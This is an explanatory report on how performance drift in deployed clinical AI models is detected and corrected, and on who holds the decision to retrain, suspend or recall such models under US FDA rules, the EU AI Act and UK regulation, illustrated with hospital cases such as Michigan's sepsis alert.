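# Who should trigger retraining or recall of a deployed AI model after odd behaviour

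## From an odd output to a changed or withdrawn model

A deployed AI model can begin to behave in ways that its users did not expect and cannot readily explain. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, goes off for patients who do not have it. A program that reads mammograms flags three times as many women for further tests as it used to. Someone then has to decide whether to ignore the behaviour, stop using the model, adjust it, retrain it or withdraw it. It is hard to say who should decide, mainly because the person who notices a fault, the company that can repair it and the authority that can compel a repair are usually different.

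The best evidence comes from medical devices, whose reporting and recall system is the oldest and best documented. The company able to repair a device is usually its manufacturer, which is legally responsible for it. The hospital is the user organisation, and its nurses and doctors are the frontline users.

### The chain of decisions

In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a sepsis-alerting model made by Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records. The pandemic had changed the hospital's patients, and the model was producing spurious alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital's clinical AI committee, rather than Epic, made the decision. Who triggers retraining or recall is about six separate questions, and each can have a different answer.

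Frontline users are usually the first to notice odd behaviour, because they can see when an output clashes with their own judgement. They are much better at noticing unwanted outputs than missing ones. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced faults in the alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. These alerts used hand-written rules rather than machine learning, but AI models can fail in similar ways. One alert reminded doctors to test thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can disturb it. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed, but nobody updated the rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so the reminders declined gradually instead of stopping at once. A researcher found the fault by chance in February 2013 while demonstrating the system to outsiders, and staff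 fixed it the next day. By then, about 9,800 reminders had failed to appear.

Another alert at the same hospital began recommending aspirin and similar drugs for heart patients who were already taking them, because a drug-classification service had broken after a server restart. Users complained almost at once, but the teams involved needed weeks to find the cause. In the first failure, the slow step was noticing the problem, so a rule that sped up only noticing or only diagnosis would have done little for one of the two failures.

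A nurse who distrusts an alert can ignore it without reporting it, and many presumably do. Finlayson and colleagues want hospitals to make reporting easy and to tell the person who reported a concern what came of it. The law determines whether the hospital must then pass the report on to the manufacturer or a regulator.

No single party knows enough to diagnose a model's odd behaviour. The hospital knows whether it has bought new scanners or merged with a rural clinic, while the manufacturer knows what data went into the model. In *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) set out the consensus of an expert group hosted by the UK's medical device regulator. They propose checking first whether performance has really fallen, then whether the patients or the measurements have changed, and then whether the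 labels or diagnostic criteria have. They acknowledge that this process ranks the likely causes without proving any of them.

A model can be suspended before anyone has found the cause of its odd behaviour. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest matching the response to the speed and size of the change. A sudden, large change in a diagnostic or triage system may justify stopping it at once, while a slow, small one in a screening tool can wait for recalibration during routine maintenance. A hospital can suspend a model only on its own wards, though other hospitals may be running the same model with the same fault.

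Then somebody, in practice often the manufacturer, picks a remedy, and somebody has to accept that it worked and put the model back into service. That last step gets little attention. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that hospitals run a model silently, hiding its output from clinicians, before using it in a new setting. The same trial would suit a repaired model, but the hospital would have to run it on a repair it did not make.

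According to Rotalinti and colleagues, emerging guidance gives the manufacturer the main responsibility for monitoring, and regulators only check that it happens. At Michigan, however, the hospital acted.

### Three kinds of drift

A model uses inputs X, such as age, blood pressure or the pixels of a scan, to predict an outcome Y. Drift is a change after deployment in X, in Y or in the relation between them.

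In covariate drift, the distribution of the inputs, P(X), changes. Rotalinti and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a program that detects early Alzheimer's disease from recorded speech. Its developers trained it on native English speakers from one region. When it is used across the whole country, it flags healthy people with other accents and dialects as impaired. Covariate drift can cause problems even when the model is still right about each patient. If patients are older and sicker than before, more of them cross the threshold for treatment and the clinic fills up.

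In target drift, the outcome, P(Y), becomes more or less common. The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than five million veterans for their risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days, using a formula fitted to 2016 data. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of veterans with such an outcome fell from 3.8% in 2017 to 3.0% in 2021. The cut-off studied always flags the top tenth of scores, so the number of flags stayed the same while true cases became fewer. Of the veterans flagged, 18.3% had the outcome at the start of the period and 14.3% at the end, and false positives rose by about 18,300 people. The formula still caught roughly half of the true cases. Nineteen of its inputs had also shifted, so target drift was not the only change.

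Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome given the inputs. Michigan's sepsis model is the standard example. A fever in a hospital patient was much stronger evidence of bacterial sepsis before 2020 than it was once many patients had fevers from COVID-19.

Textbook definitions separate the kinds of drift by holding something fixed. For example, *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) defines covariate drift as a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Such clean cases are rare in hospitals. A sepsis model that works will prompt earlier treatment, which changes the patients' vital signs, the tests doctors order and the link between signs and outcome all at once. Rotalinti and colleagues call it an open problem to determine how much of a decline each kind of drift has caused.

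### Calibration

A model is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities agree with observed frequencies. The *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives the example of a breast cancer model. If the model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients to whom it assigns a 20% probability should have cancer. Calibration is separate from discrimination, the ability to rank sicker patients above healthier ones, so a model can rank patients perfectly and still give probabilities that are all too low.

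Guan and colleagues describe how that happens. A model learns its probabilities in a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, then moves to one where 20% do. Suppose that septic patients look the same in both hospitals and are just more common in the second. The odds of sepsis before looking at any patient are 10 to 90 in the first hospital and 20 to 80 in the second, which is 2.25 times higher. Every patient's odds should rise by that factor. A patient whom the model puts at 20% (odds of 0.25) then has odds of 0.56, or a 36% chance.

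The order of the patients has not changed, so the repair is cheap. Recalibration of this sort usually takes the form

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

where the intercept a moves all the predictions up or down together and the slope b spreads them out or squeezes them in. In the sepsis example b stays at 1 and a is the logarithm of 2.25, about 0.81. Nobody has to touch the model's insides.

### Why a locked model still drifts

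Most of the models described so far were locked. The FDA defines a locked model as one that gives the same output every time for the same input and does not change with use. The quality of those outputs can still change, because it depends on which patients arrive and what happens to them.

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, used old records from an emergency department near Perth, Australia. They trained a model on visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients would need a bed, then ran it unchanged on 455,496 visits from the next six years. The model still ranked patients well. The chance that it scored a randomly chosen admitted patient above one who went home averaged 0.875, slightly better than in training. But the typical gap between predicted and observed rates roughly quadrupled,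 and its forecast of the beds needed was off by 7.4 a day on average. A hospital that monitored only how well the model ranked patients would have missed this decline. Retraining every three or six months cut the forecast error to about 4 beds a day.

Retraining did not fully fix the problem, since the bed error rose slowly even in the retrained versions. The researchers point out that each round of retraining used all the earlier data, so a recent shift could easily get lost among years of older visits.

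A continuously learning model, by contrast, takes in new data and changes its behaviour through a defined process, so whoever designs that process decides in advance when the model retrains. Guan and colleagues warn that such models can suffer from catastrophic forgetting, a fault that locked models cannot have, in which an update makes a model worse at things it had already learned, such as recognising a rare disease. Users of general-purpose models can face something similar, because the developer may update the model without changing the product's name. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, answered a set of radiology exam questions twice, some months apart, and gave a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of those differences may come from the ordinary randomness of text generation, which a user cannot easily distinguish from the effects of an update.

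### Faults that look like drift

A broken data feed and a failing model can look the same to ward staff. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly deteriorated after the hospital switched its data software from CareVue to MetaVision, which recorded the same measurements slightly differently. Researchers changed how the data entered the model, and it worked again with both products.

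Updates to other software in the building can do the same damage without anyone making the connection. The mammography program with three times the usual call-backs is a real case, which Rotalinti and colleagues take from an earlier evaluation. An update to the X-ray equipment had changed the look of the images, while the AI model had stayed the same. They class this as covariate drift, which is formally right because the inputs changed, but the cause lay with the equipment's maker, and that matters for deciding who should act. At Brigham and Women's, an upgrade to the record system caused it to suggest mammograms and cholesterol tests for a healthy two-month-old boy. In a small survey by Wright and colleagues, 18 of the 29 hospital information chiefs who responded had seen alerts malfunction at the time of such an upgrade.

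Sometimes a model works as intended, but people use it for something else. In *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter to doctors and hospitals, the FDA warned about software that moves brain scans with a suspected blocked artery to the front of the queue. The software cannot rule out a blockage, but the agency had information suggesting that some users might not know this, a problem that retraining would not fix.

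Some models were poor from the start. *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes a study of the sepsis model at Michigan on patients from 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and often raised false alarms, which complicates its use as the standard example of drift. COVID-19 made it bad enough to switch off, but it would still have been weak if its earlier performance had been restored.

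### The remedies compared

Guan and colleagues compare applying the same fix to every decline with treating a patient without a diagnosis. The remedies also differ in how fast they work, how easy they are to undo and who has the technical means to apply them. The speeds below are rough and vary by product.

| Remedy | Speed | Reversibility | Who is technically able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold change | Minutes to apply; days or weeks to choose the new value | Full | Manufacturer; user organisation if the software exposes the setting |
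| Recalibration of scores | Days to weeks, given recent cases with known outcomes | Full | Manufacturer; user organisation with its own data staff and access to the scores |
| Retraining | Weeks to months, with testing | Only if someone kept the old version | Whoever holds the model's parameters and suitable data, usually the manufacturer |
| Rollback | Hours for a hosted model, longer for installed copies | Full | Manufacturer or developer |
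| Suspension | Immediate at one site | Full, but users lose the model's help meanwhile | User organisation at its own site; whoever hosts the model, everywhere |
| Recall | Days to months, since every site must act | Easy for a warning, hard for a removal | Manufacturer, with user organisations carrying it out |

Changing the threshold, the score above which the model raises a flag, is the simplest form of recalibration. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They ran Google's mammography model silently at 12 London screening sites in 2023, with a threshold chosen on data from 2016. The model would have called back 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The model's ranking of cases had not worsened,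 and when the researchers adjusted the threshold after about two weeks, the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

That is quick, but it involves a medical trade-off. A stricter threshold spares some women needless tests but risks missing some cancers, and at the second service the model was still calling back twice as many women as the human reader. Who chooses the threshold depends partly on the product's design. In London, Google's researchers and their hospital colleagues chose it. In a rival product, which *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* evaluated on Swedish scans, the user sets the score above which the software marks a suspicious spot. The default is 60 out of 100.

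*Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, a review of AI in diabetic kidney disease, recommends adjusting the model's intercept and slope first, then partially or fully retraining it if needed. This is sensible when the outcome rate has drifted. It is less sensible for concept drift, because the model may now be ranking patients in the wrong order, and adjusting the intercept cannot fix that. None of these steps fixes a broken data feed.

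Rollback helps only when the newest version caused the trouble. A locked model that has drifted has no better earlier version to return to. Only suspension works whatever the cause, and a hospital can do it alone, though it must then go without the model. A recall reaches every site, and for software it is often a patch or a warning rather than a physical return. It requires someone who knows where all the copies are, normally the manufacturer.

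## Who holds the decision under current law

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device makes most of the regulated decisions about a fault, including whether it is serious enough to report, whether to recall the product and how to repair it. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but they need not report a fault that has not yet hurt anyone, and the reporting rules do not require them to stop using the product. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law whose main rules for high-risk systems take effect in 2027 and 2028, will require a hospital to suspend a model that it has reason to think is dangerous. The FDA and the EU's national authorities can force a product out of use, though under quite different conditions.

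### Prediction tools outside device law

The American rules apply only to software that counts as a medical device, and many clinical prediction tools do not. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some decision-support software out of the definition. A law firm's briefing, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), lists four tests, and software must pass all of them to escape:

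- It does not process medical images or signals from diagnostic instruments.
- It displays or analyses medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

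Programs that read mammograms or brain scans fail the first test, so they are devices. The hand-written alerts that Wright and colleagues investigated in Boston almost certainly pass all four, in which case nobody had to report the missing thyroid reminders to the FDA.

Risk scores are harder to classify. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA was wary of them and expected exempt software to offer more than one recommendation. It relaxed both positions in January 2026. Cooley gives the example that the FDA now does not intend to regulate software that estimates the risk of a heart attack or similar event from test results, lifestyle and demographic details. Software remains a device if its output requires a response within about 24 hours. CITI Program, a provider of research training, lists sepsis and stroke alerts among the examples.

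The FDA worries that urgent advice will lead to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it. A doctor in a hurry may have no time to review the basis for an alert. Cooley considers the evidence thin because the agency cites only one article, published by an aerospace institute in 2004. The guidance is also non-binding, which leaves borderline products open to argument.

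The Veterans Health Administration's risk formula is probably one of those borderline products. It works from records rather than images, and its warnings are not urgent. If it falls outside device law, the extra false positives that Kolla and colleagues counted would not trigger any of the duties described below. When a tool is outside device law, the hospital decides whether to retrain or withdraw it if the hospital built it. Otherwise, who decides depends largely on the hospital's contract with the supplier.

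### What manufacturers and hospitals must report in the US

If a product is a medical device, its reporting deadlines are short and fairly clear. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* summarises them and matches the regulation.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to | FDA | 30 calendar days |
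| Manufacturer | A malfunction likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | An event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or one the FDA has asked about in writing | FDA | 5 work days |
| Hospital | A death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days |
| Hospital | A serious injury | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |
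| Hospital | A malfunction without death or serious injury | Nobody, though it may report voluntarily | None |

Hospitals also send the FDA a yearly summary of the deaths and serious injuries they have reported. Nursing homes and outpatient clinics have the same duties as hospitals, but a doctor's private office has none.

The last row of the table matters most for drift. *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and the specifications include every claim on the label. A single wrong prediction is presumably not a malfunction, because no label claims perfect accuracy. If the label claims the software finds 90% of blocked arteries and it now finds 70%, that looks like a malfunction, but detecting it requires counting many cases. The manufacturer has a duty to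 report malfunctions but may never see the patients' outcomes, while the hospital that knows those outcomes has no duty to report.

A manufacturer that does collect outcomes can be required to report within five days because of its own statistics. Under *§ 803.53* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, it may learn of the need for action from any information, including a trend analysis. The trend must still involve a reportable event, and the five days start only when an employee with relevant responsibilities, such as a manager of regulatory staff, learns that action is necessary.

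Manufacturers and hospitals need not report a harm if someone qualified to make a medical judgement could reasonably conclude that the device did not contribute to it. The first person to make that judgement works for the manufacturer or the hospital. The duty to report is broad in principle, since a device can contribute through poor design, unclear labelling or even a user's mistake. But AI software often advises a doctor who makes the final decision, so it is easy to blame the doctor or the disease.

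### Recalls and the FDA's power to order them

Manufacturers start almost all device recalls voluntarily, according to FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*. A recall can involve removing the product or correcting it where it is, including by repair, adjustment or relabelling. Sending every hospital a new alert threshold would therefore count as a recall if the FDA considered the old version to violate the law.

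The manufacturer can start a correction or removal without waiting for permission. If the purpose is to reduce a risk to health, eCFR's *§ 806.10 Reports of corrections and removals* requires the manufacturer to report the action within 10 working days of starting it, unless it has already reported the matter as an adverse event. The FDA then grades the recall from Class I, where serious harm or death is reasonably probable, to Class III, where harm is unlikely. It also reviews the plan and decides when the recall is over.

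Manufacturers do not have to report routine servicing or changes that improve a product without reducing a health risk. The FDA's examples of routine servicing include calibration and replacing batteries. It probably has physical instruments in mind, but a manufacturer could argue that scheduled recalibration of a model also qualifies. Recalibration after an unexpected fault would be harder to defend as routine, because the definition excludes unexpected repairs. The manufacturer makes the initial judgement here too, and must keep a record of corrections it does not report. A change may separately need the FDA's authorisation unless it falls under a predetermined change control plan that the agency has already approved.

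If a manufacturer refuses to act, the FDA can order a recall, though it rarely does. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Recall Authority* describes two stages, of which the first, a suspension, is quicker. After giving the company a chance to consult, the agency may order it to stop distributing the device and to tell hospitals and health professionals to stop using it. The company can then ask for a hearing, ordinarily within 10 working days of the order. The agency can order a recall only after that process has ended or the company has passed up its chance to object.

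Before making the first order, the FDA must find a "reasonable probability" that the device would cause serious harm or death, which the regulation defines as more likely than not. This test is awkward for a statistical product because the definition leaves it unclear whether the probability is that of harming a given patient or of harming anyone at all. A program that misses one extra stroke in every few hundred scans is unlikely to harm any given patient, but it will almost certainly harm somebody if a thousand hospitals use it. The FDA must also leave a device in hospitals if removing it would be more dangerous than keeping it, unless an equivalent replacement is immediately available.

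All of these powers depend on somebody noticing a problem. Section 522 of the federal device law lets the FDA order a manufacturer to look for one. FDA's *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Program* explains that the power covers devices in the middle and highest of three risk classes, Class II and Class III, if they meet any one of four conditions:

- Failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences.
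- Doctors are expected to use the device significantly in children.
- The device stays implanted for more than a year.
- The device supports or sustains life outside a hospital or similar facility.

The first condition is the most relevant to AI. According to eCFR's *General Provisions*, device failure includes any deviation from performance specifications, which seems to cover drift. A study under section 522 could therefore supply the outcome data that ordinary reporting misses. The study would not require anyone to retrain the model, and the FDA would still need its other powers to deal with a bad result.

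### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act calls the company that sells a system its provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Under *Article 26* (European Commission), a deployer such as a hospital must monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions. If the hospital has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale.

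This gives the hospital a duty as well as a power, and the hospital does not need to know the cause or wait until someone is hurt. But unlike the rules for FDA recall orders, Article 26 has no exception for a flawed system that is still better than nothing. A hospital whose sepsis model has begun to miss cases might reasonably want to keep it running while nurses make extra checks, but Article 26, read literally, would require the hospital to switch it off if the danger remained. The duty also covers only risks from use according to the instructions, so it may not apply when staff wrongly rely on a triage program to rule out a stroke.

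After a serious incident, the hospital must immediately tell the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authority. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duties. It must also keep any automatic system logs it controls for at least six months, which should help whoever investigates the cause.

Under Article 20 of the Act, a provider with reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the organisations using it. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A provider must report as soon as it establishes a likely causal link with the system, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.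 A provider can meet the deadline with an incomplete first report.

These deadlines are shorter than the American 30 days, but an incident counts as serious under the Act only if it has caused harm to a person, property, the environment, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights. American manufacturers must also report a malfunction that could cause serious injury if it happened again. Under the AI Act, authorities learn of near misses mainly through the hospital's duty to suspend use and inform.

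### The ban on altering the evidence

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action without delay. But it must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes. This makes sense for a model that is easy to overwrite, because a company that retrains a faulty model and deletes the old parameters may destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

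The ban could slow a repair if lawyers read it broadly. Its wording covers investigations that alter the system. Article 73 lists corrective action as part of the investigation, so a cautious provider would assume that the ban covers repairs, although one could argue that a repair is not an investigation. The ban does not require the provider to wait for approval, so a provider could send a short first report the same day, preserve the faulty version with its settings and logs, and then install the patch. The provider can suspend the system from the start, because suspension does not alter it. A model that learns continuously is harder to handle, because it may keep changing until somebody freezes it.

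### When the authorities can order a withdrawal

An authority that receives an incident report has seven days to take appropriate measures. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text of the Act, which also gives the authority broader powers. If an authority has sufficient reason to consider a system a risk, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The company has 15 working days to do so, unless the authority or the law for that product sets a shorter deadline. If the company fails to act, the authority can ban or recall the system in its own country, and other countries and the Commission then have three months to object.

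Here, recall means getting a system returned, taking it out of service or disabling it. Withdrawal means stopping further supply, so on its own it would leave a faulty model running in hospitals that already had it.

An authority can also require action on a high-risk system that complies with every rule but still endangers people. This provision suits drift particularly well, because a model may have met all the requirements when it went on sale and drifted since. The authority would not have to show that the provider had broken the law or, unlike the FDA, find that serious harm was more likely than not. The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models.

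### Medical devices and the amended timetable

The AI Act's incident rules mostly leave medical devices to existing law. For a high-risk AI system that is a device, or a safety component of one, Article 73 limits reporting to breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. A program's discrimination against patients from one ethnic group might be reportable under Article 73, while a missed stroke that leaves a patient disabled would be reported under the EU's Medical Device Regulation.

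That regulation already sets reporting deadlines of 15 days for a serious incident, 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health, and two days for a serious public health threat. It also contains nearly the same ban on altering the evidence. It covers quick fixes more explicitly than the AI Act. A manufacturer must normally report a safety correction before carrying it out, but may act first if the correction is urgent.

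The duty to suspend is new for hospitals, but it will not apply to them for some time. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed most duties for high-risk systems, largely because the technical standards were not ready. According to Cooley, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices. The list also includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so a triage tool that is itself a medical device could arguably fall under both dates.

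The postponement covers the chapter that contains the duties of providers and deployers. It does not mention the reporting duty in Article 73, which starts on 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But the postponed chapter also contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so the reporting duty presumably applies to few systems before December 2027.

The Commission can also limit some of the Act's requirements for medical devices where device law gives equal or better protection. In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the Commission must specify the details by 2 August 2027, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, gives August 2028. The articles it can limit include the provider's duty of corrective action but not Article 26, so the hospital's duty to suspend should remain.

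A much larger exception covers systems already on the market. They are generally exempt from the new duties unless their design changes significantly after the relevant date, and units of the same model sold later can be exempt too, as Cooley explains. This could discourage repairs, because a provider with an old, drifting model might prefer a small recalibration to a thorough redesign that would make the whole Act apply to its product. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but it is unclear which public hospitals that covers.

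The AI Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025 for the European Commission's guidance on serious incidents, but the guidance was still a draft in September, when the Commission invited comments on it (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). The consultation closed on 7 November, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. No final version seems to have appeared, so companies should treat the guidance as a draft.

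### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. In Great Britain, device regulations in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to report incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) within the same 15-, 10- and two-day limits as EU device law. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. Clinicians can voluntarily report problems through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. The agency can order a company to suspend supply of a dangerous device or to recall it.

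England also has two NHS safety standards for health software, whether or not the software is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the developer and DCB0160 to the organisation that adopts the product. Each requires a hazard log and a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician. The adopter's duties continue through updates and eventual removal, so a hospital should reassess a model when the supplier changes it. A named person in the hospital therefore has a formal part in the decision, but the standards impose no automatic duty to suspend use like the one in Article 26.

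### One fault under both systems

Suppose a program that prioritises brain scans with suspected blocked arteries goes on sale in September 2028, just after the AI Act's duties for devices begin. A hospital in Ohio and one in Lyon buy it. The next spring, both update their scanners, the images change slightly, and the program starts missing blockages.

In each hospital, a radiologist catches two strokes that the program missed before the misses cause any harm. In Ohio, the hospital decides whether to tell anyone. If it tells the manufacturer, the manufacturer decides whether another miss would be likely to cause serious injury, and if so, it has 30 days to inform the FDA. In Lyon, the hospital must decide whether the program may endanger patients when staff use it as instructed. Two missed strokes are probably enough to conclude that it may. The hospital must then switch the program off and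 inform the provider and the French authority.

Suppose neither hospital reacts, and a third miss leaves a patient permanently disabled. The Ohio hospital has 10 work days to tell the manufacturer, which then has 30 calendar days to tell the FDA, so the FDA may not hear for about six weeks. If the manufacturer concludes that the public is at substantial risk, the five-day limit applies instead. The Lyon hospital must tell the provider immediately. The provider then reports under device law, probably within 10 days, since nobody anticipated the injury.

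In both countries, the manufacturer investigates and chooses the repair, but the investigation will make little progress unless each hospital mentions its scanner update. In the US, the manufacturer can start a correction at once and report it within 10 working days if the change does not need authorisation first. In France, it must inform the authority before making any change that could hide the cause, and it should normally report the correction in advance unless the danger is urgent.

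Other hospitals may have the same scanners, so somebody has to decide whether to recall the program. In both systems, the manufacturer decides first. If it refuses, the FDA can order it to tell American hospitals to stop using the program, but only after finding that serious harm is more likely than not. The French authority can require a correction or recall if the program breaks the rules, or if it is dangerous despite complying with them.

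Once the patch arrives, the Ohio hospital decides when to switch the program back on, and the FDA decides separately when the recall is complete. The Lyon hospital also decides for itself, unless the French authority has banned the program. Neither hospital has an explicit duty to run the patched version silently on its own scans first, even though the fault began with its own scanners.

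## The case for the manufacturer deciding

American and European law both leave the first decision about a faulty device to its manufacturer. The device industry likes this arrangement, and many of its customers partly support it. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that health care groups were lobbying the FDA that October to make technology companies responsible for how such devices perform, arguing that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it.

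### What the manufacturer knows and can do

The manufacturer chose the training data, so it should know which kinds of patients and scanners were rare in that data. It also has test results for each version and can examine how the model processes a suspicious scan. A hospital usually sees only the model's inputs and outputs. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), sent on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organisations, concedes that this limited view makes it harder for hospitals to find flaws.

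The manufacturer also receives reports from every site. Suppose a program normally misses 10% of blocked arteries in the brain, and a fault in a new version raises that to 20%. A hospital that scans 30 such patients a year would see about six misses instead of three. Even without the fault, it would see six or more about one year in fourteen, so it could easily dismiss the increase as chance. Across 100 hospitals of that size, misses would rise from about 300 a year to about 600, which chance could not plausibly explain.

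Usually only the manufacturer can retrain the model, and it can supply the repaired version to every hospital. If 100 hospitals each made their own adjustments, they would be using 100 slightly different products. The manufacturer would learn little about the other versions from one hospital's complaint, and nobody would have tested most of them properly.

Finally, the manufacturer answers to regulators, and often to courts, for what its product does. If a hospital could order the manufacturer to retrain a model, the manufacturer might have to pay for harm caused by the hospital's decision. Each could also blame the other if the retraining made things worse.

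These are good reasons to let the manufacturer design the repair. They are less convincing as reasons to let it decide whether one is needed, because that decision depends on what happened to patients and how much the company is willing to spend.

### How a complaint becomes a recall

Manufacturers already handle faults through a quality management system, the set of written procedures, records and responsibilities a company uses to control its products. The FDA's current rules for these systems took effect in February 2026 and incorporate an international standard, ISO 13485. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA), an American trade group, argues that the necessary controls exist. *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, reports that MDMA cites the standard's clauses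 on feedback, complaints, defective products and improvement as evidence.

Suppose a radiologist emails the manufacturer that its stroke program missed two blocked arteries. The email counts as a complaint under the standard, which defines one as any written, electronic or spoken allegation that a product is deficient in something like safety or performance. Staff first record the product, the date, the sender, what happened and, ideally, the software version. They also decide whether the company must report the event to a regulator.

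To investigate, engineers might then ask for the two scans, run them through the same version of the program and search for similar complaints. If the company decides not to investigate, it must record why. If it finds that another party, such as the scanner's maker, contributed to the problem, the company and that party must exchange the relevant information.

This step suits a broken part better than a statistical model. A cracked tube is plainly a defect, but the program is expected to miss some blocked arteries, so an investigator can truthfully close each complaint as an expected error while the miss rate doubles. The standard also requires companies to analyse their feedback data for trends, which should catch this, but a count of complaints is a poor substitute for a miss rate, which also depends on how many blocked arteries the program had the chance to find.

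If the investigation finds a fault, the company considers both a correction, which deals with the immediate problem, and a corrective action, which removes the cause so that the problem does not recur. If a scanner update had changed the images, the correction might be to change the alert threshold, and the corrective action might be to start testing the program on each new version of the scanner's software. The company must verify that the corrective action does not make the product less safe and later review whether it worked.

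The recall decision concerns the copies already in use. The company works out which hospitals have the faulty version, how likely it is to hurt someone and how badly. Medical, quality and regulatory staff typically make that assessment together, and senior managers may have to approve the result. The company can then leave the product alone, send a warning, install a patch or withdraw it.

The procedure is sensible, but companies do not always follow it well. RAPS lists complaint handling and feedback among the most common problems that FDA inspectors have recorded under the new rules. The list covers all devices, not just AI, but it weakens the claim that the existing system is enough.

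### The FDA's request and the replies

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledged that companies evaluate many of these devices mainly on old data or fixed benchmarks, which cannot predict how the devices will behave as conditions change. The agency asked which methods people already use at scale, what should trigger a closer evaluation, and how organisations respond when performance declines. It did not ask who should make the decision, and it stressed that it was not proposing any policy.

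The trade publication MedTech Dive reported more than 100 replies. AdvaMed, the other main American device trade group, warned that duplicative or prescriptive new requirements could harm safety and innovation. It wanted the FDA to rely on existing quality systems and international standards, with more monitoring for riskier products. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, also favoured existing systems and said manufacturers already study device logs and complaints. Masimo, another device company, supported a risk-based approach.

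MDMA went further, suggesting that locked models may carry less risk and may not need monitoring after sale. It would reserve special requirements for special cases, such as models that continue to learn. Its argument about locked models is the weakest part of the industry's case, because locked models drift too, as the hospital admission model near Perth did.

The American College of Surgeons wanted manufacturers to monitor deployed AI models, rather than surgeons or other clinicians. The American Hospital Association also argued that manufacturers must be responsible for the "ongoing integrity" of what they sell, partly because some hospitals lack the staff to check it.

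The industry wants manufacturers to keep their discretion under existing rules, but the hospitals want the FDA to give manufacturers new duties, ranging from periodic revalidation to continuous surveillance depending on the risk. The hospitals' association also asked for standards that set performance metrics, thresholds for further evaluation and requirements to tell users how a product is performing. A manufacturer bound by such thresholds would have less freedom to decide that a decline in performance did not matter.

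Both sides call their approach risk-based, which hides much of their disagreement. MDMA uses the phrase to argue that most products need nothing beyond the ordinary rules, while the hospital association uses it to decide how much extra monitoring each product should get.

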